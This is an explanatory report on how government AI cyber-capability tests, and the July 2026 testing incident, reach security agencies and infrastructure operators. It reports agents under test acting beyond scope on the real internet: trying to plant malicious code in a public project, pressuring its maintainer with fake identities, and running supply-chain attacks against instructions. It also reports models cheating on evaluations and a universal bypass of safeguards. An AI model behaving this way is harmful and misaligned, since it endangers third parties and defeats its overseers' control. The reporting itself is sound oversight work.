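AISI gave both models two kinds of test. In the first, a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI has 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, and they test separate skills, such as taking a program apart to see how it works or breaking badly designed encryption. The second, a cyber range, tests whether the model can combine many skills in one long attack.

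The most relevant range here, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, and the attack takes 32 steps. The model begins with access to the network but no passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move between machines and finally reach a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

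AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step of the test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

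OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and published AISI's results the same day in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). AISI published its own account about a week later. Willison (2026), a widely read software blogger, linked to that account on 30 April and pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that, by AISI's account, GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts.

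Neither model could finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed both ranges.

| Published in 2026 | Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" | Expert tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, AISI | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not completed | 73% |
| 23 April, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 1 of 10 | Not completed | 66.7% |
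| About 30 April, AISI, via The Decoder | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed | 71.4% |
| May, AISI | Newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May, AISI | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given | Not given |

The three figures for GPT-5.5 on the same range may not show progress, because ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one success in ten with anything up to about 45%. AISI also announced in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a success may not always reflect the skill the testers wanted to measure. A defender can safely conclude that these two models sometimes complete the attack and that earlier ones did not, but the scores are not a sound basis for ranking the two.

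The ranges were also easier to attack than many real networks, because they had no security staff trying to stop the attack and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had network access, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The "Cooling Tower" results matter most to water and power companies, which could easily have missed the change in them. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed on this industrial range, but warned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. The warning proved justified within weeks, when a newer version succeeded. But AISI reported that success in a post about doubling times, which an engineer at a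 waterworks had no particular reason to open.

### What system cards reveal

Most people who read about an institute's tests probably do so in a system card, because the developer publishes it on launch day. OpenAI wrote the GPT-5.5 card, including the sentences that begin "UK AISI judges". No public record shows whether AISI approved those sentences.

In the card, OpenAI devoted several paragraphs to AISI's cyber tests, including scores, margins of error and the limits of the ranges, but gave no figures for CAISI's. It wrote that GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag challenges and a test of finding software flaws, and that CAISI's experts saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex when they probed the model by hand. A cyber agency couldn't do much with that description. The card doesn't show whether CAISI gave OpenAI numbers to print or asked it not to print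 any.

OpenAI's summary of AISI's work seems fair where a reader can check it. AISI had described Mythos Preview as at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended systems. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that GPT-5.5's result "may indicate" a similar ability, but GPT-5.5 had also succeeded less often. OpenAI kept AISI's point that the models would probably have scored higher with a larger token limit.

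It also reported that AISI had found a general way round GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, which worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. OpenAI reported that serious bypasses found by outside testers no longer worked on the final version, but it had organised those testing campaigns itself. The disclosure that AISI could not verify the final safeguards was still useful to any agency whose threat estimate relied on them.

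Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. That could mean CAISI found less, but CAISI might also have had a different job. According to the GPT-5.5 card, AISI tested both capabilities and cyber safeguards, while CAISI tested cyber and biological capabilities. A developer can also leave a finding out of its card, and someone who read only the card would not know.

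### How useful is each report?

AISI kept testing models before release and publishing the results afterwards. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked software suppliers in 29.2% of simulation runs without being instructed to (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI had begun releasing the model about four weeks earlier. On 1 December AISI published its Zero Energy evaluation, in which two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated network (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

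The table below scores the main publications since September 2025. Four rows are based on press accounts, so "none reported" in those rows is weaker evidence than "none". The Trends Report row is based on DSIT's summary of the report's main results.

| Publication | Model name | Attack type | Defensive step | Sector | Out before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models, Sept 2025 (NIST) | Yes | Hijacking of AI agents | None in the announcement | None; warns app developers | No |
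| Trends Report, Dec 2025 (DSIT) | None in the summary | Cyber tasks by difficulty | None in the summary | None | No |
| Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 (AISI) | Yes | Takeover of a company network | Updates, access controls, secure configuration, logging | None | Before general release |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 (AISI, via The Decoder) | Yes | Takeover of a company network | None reported | None reported | No |
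| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 (CAISI) | Yes | Separate cyber challenges | None | None | No |
| Rate of progress, May 2026 (AISI) | Yes | Company and industrial networks | Stronger basic security; refers readers to the NCSC | None | Only for the newer Mythos |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (AISI and CAISI, via TechInformed) | Yes | Takeover of a company network | None reported | None reported | Before the weights |
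| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 (AISI, via Help Net Security) | Yes | Attacks on software suppliers | Isolate and monitor the agent | None reported | No |
| Zero Energy, Dec 2026 (AISI, via Help Net Security) | Yes | Takeover of a hardened network | In the NCSC's companion post | None; all UK organisations | No |

The developer's release plan made each early report possible. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to a small group, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before publishing its weights. If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale that day, AISI's post would have come too late, like most of the other reports.

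The lack of sector advice partly reflects how the work is divided. AISI wrote in May that it tracks progress to help governments prepare, and works with organisations such as the NCSC that publish advice to businesses. This arrangement is sensible if the other organisation does write the advice, since a laboratory that tests models may not know much about hospital equipment.

### A hospital's security team reads the Mythos post

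Suppose a four-person security team at an English hospital reads AISI's post on Mythos Preview in mid-April 2026. The post is among the most useful in the table because it names the model, describes the attack and recommends some precautions.

The team first wants to know who could use this model against the hospital. For now, very few people can, because Anthropic has restricted access. AISI expects more models with the same abilities but doesn't say when. The team can't know that OpenAI will release GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, by the end of the month, or that Moonshot plans to publish Kimi K3's weights by late July.

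In AISI's test the model already had access to the network, so the result is little help in judging whether the hospital's email filter would keep an attacker out. The team should instead assume that an attacker has taken over a laptop on one ward and work out what it can reach. If the laptop can connect to the patient records, the pharmacy system and the machine that holds the backups, the hospital's network resembles the one that Mythos Preview took over.

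The post doesn't list the weaknesses the model exploited, though it refers readers to a longer paper on the ranges. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published later that month, briefly describes how AISI builds its ranges around common problems such as unpatched software, misconfigured systems and reused passwords. The team could search for all of these. It might discover, for instance, that every computer in radiology has the same administrator password, and change it that afternoon. But few hospital security teams would think to look for this information in the launch document for a different company's model.

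AISI recommends regular security updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging. The hospital's team almost certainly has these on its list already, but some are hard to follow there. A scanner may run on an old version of Windows that only the manufacturer is allowed to update, and the post has no advice for machines that nobody can patch. Logging helps only if someone reads the logs, and nobody on this team works after six. Because AISI's range had no defenders, the post doesn't show whether a night shift watching for alarms would have stopped the attack.

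The results are more useful when the team asks for money. It can tell the hospital's board that an AI model tested by a government laboratory completed an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. That is a good argument for funding a separate network for the scanners and an offline copy of the backups this year rather than in three years.

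AISI could have helped the team choose what to buy first. Its chart marks the main stages of the attack and shows how far each model got on average. If the post had also named an ordinary defence to block each stage, the hospital could have checked which ones its network lacked and started with the one for the earliest stage. The list would help attackers little, because the defences are standard, and AISI could have published it without revealing anything confidential about Anthropic's model.

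## Do UK findings reach the NCSC and the organisations it advises?

AISI's cyber findings reach the NCSC. In the best-documented case, the NCSC published advice based on a test on the same day AISI published the result. Hospitals, water companies and other operators could read the advice at the same time as the public. Most of it repeated what the NCSC had recommended earlier in the year, but it included a blunter estimate of the danger.

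### From the test to the NCSC

AISI can give the NCSC findings only on models it has been able to test, and in September 2026 its access to new models came into doubt. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* cites a Politico report, based on anonymous sources, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until the US government had tested them. AISI wrote in a letter that month that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he didn't name them all, and he conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology can't take such access for granted.

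A finding has to pass from AISI, a research body, to the NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the national security community and build on the NCSC's expertise, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. That describes the NCSC helping AISI, but it doesn't commit AISI to sending results back. Adam Beaumont, AISI's director in late 2025, had previously been GCHQ's chief AI officer. He presumably knew whom to contact at the NCSC, but that doesn't prove that any particular result went there.

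The two bodies' joint work is better evidence. In September 2025 AISI published a post, written with the NCSC, exploring how far vulnerability disclosure could be adapted to weaknesses in AI safeguards. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it. In spring 2026 they wrote another post on how defenders could use AI to strengthen their systems, investigate threats and automate their response. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI's short notice announcing that post, presented it as the defensive counterpart to AISI's research on AI agents in realistic attacks. The NCSC staff who co-wrote the post had therefore probably read AISI's results, though perhaps only the published ones.

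The NCSC has also helped design the tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a series of harder cyber ranges that the institute had built since April in consultation with the NCSC. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC helped review the security architecture of the hardest one, Zero Energy. An agency that has checked a test's design can interpret the score without much help. It also knows how the simulated network compares with those it sees at British companies, which a hospital or power company would want to know.

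### From the NCSC to companies

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders on 15 April 2026, about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. They warned that new models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

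The trade association techUK summarised the letter and AISI's analysis in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. It reported AISI's results on Mythos and said that AI capabilities were now doubling every four months instead of every eight. AISI didn't explain this change publicly until May, so if techUK took the figure from the letter, ministers had the faster rate in April and gave it to businesses several weeks before AISI's explanation.

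Ministers recommended fairly basic precautions. According to Computer Weekly, they wanted boards to discuss cyber risk regularly instead of leaving it to the IT team, and companies to plan and rehearse their response to an attack. They also recommended Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic defences, and the NCSC's free Early Warning service.

The NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts registered organisations to signs of trouble on their own networks, could be more useful to an individual operator than the letter. A general result, such as a model's score on a cyber range, wouldn't fit the service because it isn't about a particular network. But if AISI's testers found a flaw in a remote-access product, the NCSC could in principle alert the registered organisations that appear to run it. Neither techUK nor Computer Weekly mentioned whether any AISI finding had been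 shared through Early Warning.

Other public bodies pass the NCSC's advice on to their own audiences. The Northern Ireland Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* condenses a series of NCSC publications into five urgent steps. This probably helps small companies that have never visited the NCSC's website, but the advice they receive is only distantly connected to the test results.

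A restricted briefing would suit a power company better than an open letter, since officials could discuss the equipment it uses. The NCSC has long run closed groups in which operators in one sector exchange threat information, and regulators have their own contacts with the companies they oversee. Press accounts of the April letter and of the NCSC's advice in December don't mention whether officials discussed AISI's results through either channel. Because such briefings are restricted, the lack of any mention is weak evidence either way.

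### The government code pilot

AISI and NCSC specialists have also worked together on real systems. In June 2026 the government published an account of a month-long pilot in which nine government organisations used frontier models to look for weaknesses in their own code. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and AISI's parent department, ran the pilot. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* explains that the pilot took place because a high score in a simulated environment doesn't necessarily mean that a model can find and fix real vulnerabilities.

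Teams met in person each week and scanned code that the government had already published. Officials had checked this code before publication, so the teams could send it to AI companies with little extra review. The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, then developed the approaches that worked best. One team chained six AI agents so that each checked the previous one's conclusions, and a person then verified every line. Another ran ordinary scanning software first and had a model investigate what it flagged. One department turned an audit of hundreds of services into instructions that a model could reuse on any of its code.

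The teams reported 407 findings, and the models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding. Some of the weaknesses were new to the departments, while others were already known and had some other protection. The government reported that departments had fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

Those are good results for the money, but the account leaves out some things a hospital or utility would need to know before copying the pilot. It doesn't give the number of critical or new findings, so the 407 could include a few serious flaws and hundreds of trivial ones. The £13,000 excludes the specialists' time, which may well have cost more. The pilot had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show how many flaws the same people would have found with ordinary scanners. It also covered only published code, but much of the software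 in a waterworks belongs to a vendor that keeps it private.

The teams also found that agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could check them. A small utility could spend a few hundred pounds on a scan and get a list that would take its only computer specialist months to check.

AISI contributed more expertise than test results to the pilot. According to the government, the pilot supported AISI's research showing that many models slightly behind the frontier scan code about as well as the best ones when given a well-designed task. This is useful to operators such as hospital groups, which needn't wait for access to a restricted model. The finding is public, but only the nine government organisations worked alongside AISI and NCSC specialists.

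The government planned a second phase with more departments and private code. By October, Narayan said, two pilots had helped find and fix more than a thousand vulnerabilities. He also said the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix a weakness from 50 days to eight. That service is separate from the pilots, so AI scanning may not explain the improvement.

### Zero Energy

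The NCSC made its most explicit use of an AISI result on 1 December 2026, when AISI published its tests of three OpenAI models on the Zero Energy range. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it.

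Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. The network has separate areas for office work, management and research, and a dedicated computer for administrators. Software on the machines monitors for malicious activity. Unlike in AISI's earlier ranges, the designers did not plant a route that a skilled attacker could follow. The model, with its cyber safeguards disabled and no internet connection, had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

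| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short one further run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

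Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 74% to 100%. This is a much firmer result than Mythos Preview's three in ten on an easier range in April. However, every run used the same network, so the results don't show how often the models would succeed against others.

A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had planned, although they still had no login details. AISI described this as "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an attacker had already got part of the way in. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside. It is still relevant to defenders, who often plan on the assumption that an attacker will eventually take over one machine. AISI plans to correct the error and test the two starting positions separately.

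As in "The Last Ones", nobody was defending the network. Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the attacks. Even the fastest run took over five hours, so a security team working around the clock would have had time to notice something.

Some other differences from a real company made the task easier. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the security updates issued since September. Other differences made the task harder, as the network had no real users to make mistakes and none of the old equipment that many organisations still run. It also used no cloud services, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today. AISI thought the models could probably do better with improved tools, a larger budget or a person guiding them.

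Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, made the comparison with real companies in a companion post. He said the test didn't prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. AISI could hardly have made that judgement alone, because it depends on knowing how weak ordinary networks are.

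### What did operators learn on 1 December?

Haigh's advice was public. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* dates his post to 1 December, the day AISI published its result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* lists his recommendations and reports that he admitted none of them was new.

Earlier statements by NCSC officials support what he said. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reported that Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, had already told organisations to reduce their exposure and install updates quickly. Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026) reported that he warned about obsolete technology in April. Another NCSC official, Chichester, discussed similar issues in June in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity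 For Security Teams*.

| Advice on 1 December | Earlier advice | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet if they don't need it | Reduce unnecessary exposure to attack | Digital Watch |
| Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days | Expect the time for critical updates to fall from days to minutes | Sky News |
| Monitor continuously for signs of compromise | Monitor for malicious activity and respond quickly | Digital Watch |
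| Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them | Address legacy systems | Expert Insights |
| Use passkeys and protect administrators' accounts | Strengthen identity and access controls | Expert Insights |
| Rehearse the response to an attack | Plan and rehearse incident response | Computer Weekly |

An operator that had followed the NCSC all year would have found little in the list to add to its plans, but would have learned more from Haigh's assessment of the threat. Besides his estimate about British networks, he advised treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A power company whose last full review dates from 2024 can respond by commissioning a new one. He also told organisations to assume that any internet-facing system they can't scan, patch or monitor may already be compromised.

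Haigh expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber skills "during 2027", based on AISI's evidence of a four-to-six-month lag. He could have given a narrower estimate, because OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and the same lag would put an equivalent open model between January and early March 2027. AISI measured the lag on other models, and it may not hold this time. Still, "possibly by January" would be more useful than "during 2027" to a hospital deciding whether to buy offline backups before or after the end of the financial year.

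Some of the advice is also hard for operators to follow. Haigh was now asking organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, but the government's own monitoring service had cut its repair time to eight days by October, which Narayan presented as an achievement. A water company may have to stop a pump and test an update before installing it, and it can't do that every day. Chichester was more realistic in June, when he said that nobody can patch everything and that system design would have to provide some of the protection.

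The advice in these press accounts was for organisations in general. Zero Energy represents a research company's Windows network and has no pumps, scanners or grid controls, so it gave AISI and the NCSC no sector-specific results to pass on. A water company could apply the finding to its billing and email systems and to any connection between them and its control room.

In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* had given operators a more pointed warning of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and had urged investment to correct years of "tech on the cheap". The NCSC may have known the Zero Energy results by then, but no public record shows when it received them.

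### Who knew about Zero Energy first?

AISI's findings came out on Tuesday 1 December. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already received them before his public warning about AI on Monday, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. No British official document seen in the coverage confirms this, but it fits with how closely he was following AISI's work that weekend.

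OpenAI probably knew even earlier. It told reporters that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and developers normally receive AISI's results. The model was released about two weeks before AISI published the findings. OpenAI said it had released the model with stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, but didn't say whether the Zero Energy result had prompted them.

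The NCSC must have had the result before publication, since Haigh's post discussed it in detail on the same day. The agency had also helped with the design, so it may well have heard within days of the first successful run. It isn't clear whether the NCSC heard before the Prime Minister did.

| Recipient | Knew by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably before the model's release in mid-November | It supplied the model; the date is an inference |
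| The Prime Minister | Monday 30 November | One press report |
| The NCSC | Before publication on 1 December | Its companion post |
| The public | Tuesday 1 December | AISI's post |

Operators may have heard through the NCSC's closed groups, but the accounts above place nobody outside government and OpenAI ahead of the public.

AISI had also written to Burnham that weekend, in a letter from its two directors dated 29 November. AISI posted it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). Burnham had asked for its publication, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That afternoon he cited it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

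The passages journalists quoted are about whether people will be able to control AI, not attacks on networks. The directors wrote that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They stressed their uncertainty but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. None of the quoted passages mentions Zero Energy, so AISI may have briefed Burnham on it separately.

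Burnham had reasons to be interested in cyber results that week. An attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and he told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

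Telling the Prime Minister before the operators can therefore make sense, because he can fund a hospital's backups and the NCSC can't. But a hospital can disconnect an old server without waiting for a budget, and with an earlier warning it could have done that a few days sooner.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI's tests have also created a danger that outsiders needed to know about. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that AI agents under test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet.

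AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and, as usual in its cyber tests, turned off the developers' filters. Across 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

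AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Before publishing its account, it notified GitHub, which hosted the project. The two then removed what the agent had left behind and notified the GitHub users the agent had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation, and planned an independent review by METR, which evaluates AI models.

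AISI gave no dates for these notifications, so the public account doesn't show how quickly it sent them. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, so the maintainer had to recognise the malicious code before AISI knew the agent was active. Once AISI found out, a prompt message could still have helped people check whether they had run anything the agent sent them.

AISI also didn't say whether it had notified the NCSC, though it referred readers to the NCSC's guidance and encouraged organisations to join Early Warning. In August Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, issued a statement about recent incidents in AI testing. He called for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and clear response plans, and warned that detection after the fact would not be enough. AISI acknowledged that it had relied on such detection. Whitehouse didn't say when the NCSC had learned of AISI's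 incident or what it had done in response. It would be surprising if AISI had told GitHub but not the government's own cyber agency, though neither body confirmed in these statements that the NCSC was told.

AISI gave other testers more detail than the general public needed. It published a technical report on the incident, an update on its security changes on 1 October and, later that month, an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. A laboratory with a similar setup could use these to restrict its agents' internet access or start monitoring runs as they happen.

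In the autumn, the government began working on a general procedure for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reported in October that the government was examining this with the NCSC and AISI, including how to contain such incidents and support the people affected. The announcement suggests that no settled procedure existed in July, when AISI had to handle an incident of its own.

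Ministers were also considering how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI's effects on society, criticised the lack of firm commitments. She pointed out that a reporting duty might apply only to the victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already takes that approach to cyber-attacks in general, and would require operators to report serious ones within 24 hours. If ministers do the same for AI agents, a hospital would have to tell the government that an agent had attacked it, but the company running the agent might have no duty to warn the hospital.

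## Do US findings reach CISA, the NSA and infrastructure operators?

The NSA and CISA joined the group that tests AI models alongside CAISI, so some findings very probably reach people inside each agency. There seems to be no public record of a finding reaching a power company, a water utility or a hospital. A June 2026 executive order called for several new links between AI companies, agencies and operators, but it does not provide for telling operators what a tested model can do.

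### The TRAINS Taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024. The institute's own staff could test a model, but a physicist at a weapons laboratory is better placed to judge whether the model's answer about enriching uranium is right.

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members as the Defense Department (including its AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA) and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to jointly develop tests, assess national-security risks and carry out red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The taskforce's remit includes cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as well as nuclear, chemical and biological dangers.

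Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories also joined, according to the department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). One is Idaho National Laboratory, which has long studied attacks on the equipment that controls power grids. Its engineers could probably tell whether a model that succeeds against simulated pumps or generators would also succeed against real ones.

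The taskforce continued after the change of administration. In May 2026 NIST updated its announcement to note that participants now came from more than ten agencies, but it didn't list them. The growth may be smaller than it sounds, because the founding list already named five or six bodies besides the laboratories.

Joint testing can give an agency more than a written report can. Suppose a CISA analyst sits with CAISI's team while a model attacks a simulated water utility. A report might record that the model succeeded in four of ten runs. The analyst also sees the six failures, and notices that in three of them the model got stuck at a login page that few small utilities have. She can ask for another run without that page, and suggest tricks that real attackers have used, including some that CISA knows only from classified sources. And she learns the result that afternoon instead of waiting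 weeks for a report.

What an official learns by attending a test is harder to pass on than a written report. A colleague who writes advice for water companies can read a report, but he wasn't at the test, and its terms may forbid the official to describe it to him.

CISA's membership of the taskforce in 2024 is well documented. NIST's page still lists CISA among the "initial" members, but doesn't show whether CISA staff have joined any particular test. CISA, the NSA and CAISI wrote the October 2026 guidance on AI incidents together, so the three still cooperate. Every taskforce member NIST names is a government body, and the announcement doesn't mention any product for infrastructure operators, though the taskforce may have briefed some operators privately.

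### What Executive Order 14409 provides for

The order followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for action, reportedly because he thought the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. President Trump withdrew an earlier draft hours before a planned signing ceremony. He reportedly did so at the urging of David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026). One of Sacks's arguments against the draft was that companies were already working with the government before release, partly through CAISI's tests.

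Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. These are the clauses that bear on sharing, from the text in the Federal Register:

| Clause | What agencies must do | Who stands to receive something | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(c) | Issue directives and guidance; make security tools easier to get | Federal agencies, state and local authorities, operators | 2 July |
| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | AI companies and operators that volunteer | 2 July |
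| 3(a) | Build a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills | "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" | 1 August |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary scheme for early access to models | The federal government, then "trusted partners" | 1 August |

Section 2(c) is the only one of these that mentions small operators. It requires CISA to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools and services, including, where appropriate, covered frontier models, which are those whose cyber capabilities pass the order's classified threshold. A rural hospital could use such a model to look for holes in its own network if it had someone to check the results. In the British code pilot, even teams with specialist help found that agents reported possible flaws faster than people could check them. The hospital could also receive a tool without being warned that a model released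 next month can take over networks like its own.

Section 2(d) required the Treasury to form the clearinghouse with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and get patches written and distributed. This process suits specific software flaws but not the other kinds of finding. If CAISI learned that a model could take over a simulated power company in eight runs out of ten by exploiting reused passwords and bad configuration, no vendor would have a new flaw to patch. The clearinghouse would then have nothing to process, even though real power companies would badly want to know about the result.

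Section 3(a) covers the model assessments. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials. The NSA therefore produces findings itself and depends less on CAISI for them. CISA's director should at least hear about any model the NSA is considering. NIST's director helps design the process but isn't among those to be consulted about a particular model, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

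Section 3(a) also doesn't name operators among those who may see the assessments. An official might read "researchers" broadly enough to include an analyst at the electricity sector's ISAC, and the clause doesn't forbid telling a utility. But the benchmarking process is classified, and few people at a utility have clearance. An official can cite the clause to share an assessment with OpenAI, but not to share one with a water company.

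Under section 3(b), the government gets a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so the drafters clearly had operators or their suppliers in mind. A power company chosen as a partner could still get the model up to a month after the government.

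Sacks wrote that the scheme was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber skills, not for incremental versions, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). That could leave out some important results. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete the simulated attack on an industrial control system. On Sacks's reading, a developer might not have had to offer that version for review, though the classified threshold may still cover such versions.

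The scheme is voluntary, since section 3(c) of the order rules out using it to require licences or advance clearance for models. The order also doesn't give anyone a right to enforce it in court, so an operator that receives nothing can't sue under it.

### What followed the deadlines

CISA acted first, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. Federal agencies must now decide which flaws to fix soonest by considering whether a machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, and how much control it would give. In some cases they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch. CISA (2026) describes this as a practical approach for any organisation, though only federal agencies have to follow it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based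 on Risk* quotes the agency's acting director strongly encouraging others to do the same.

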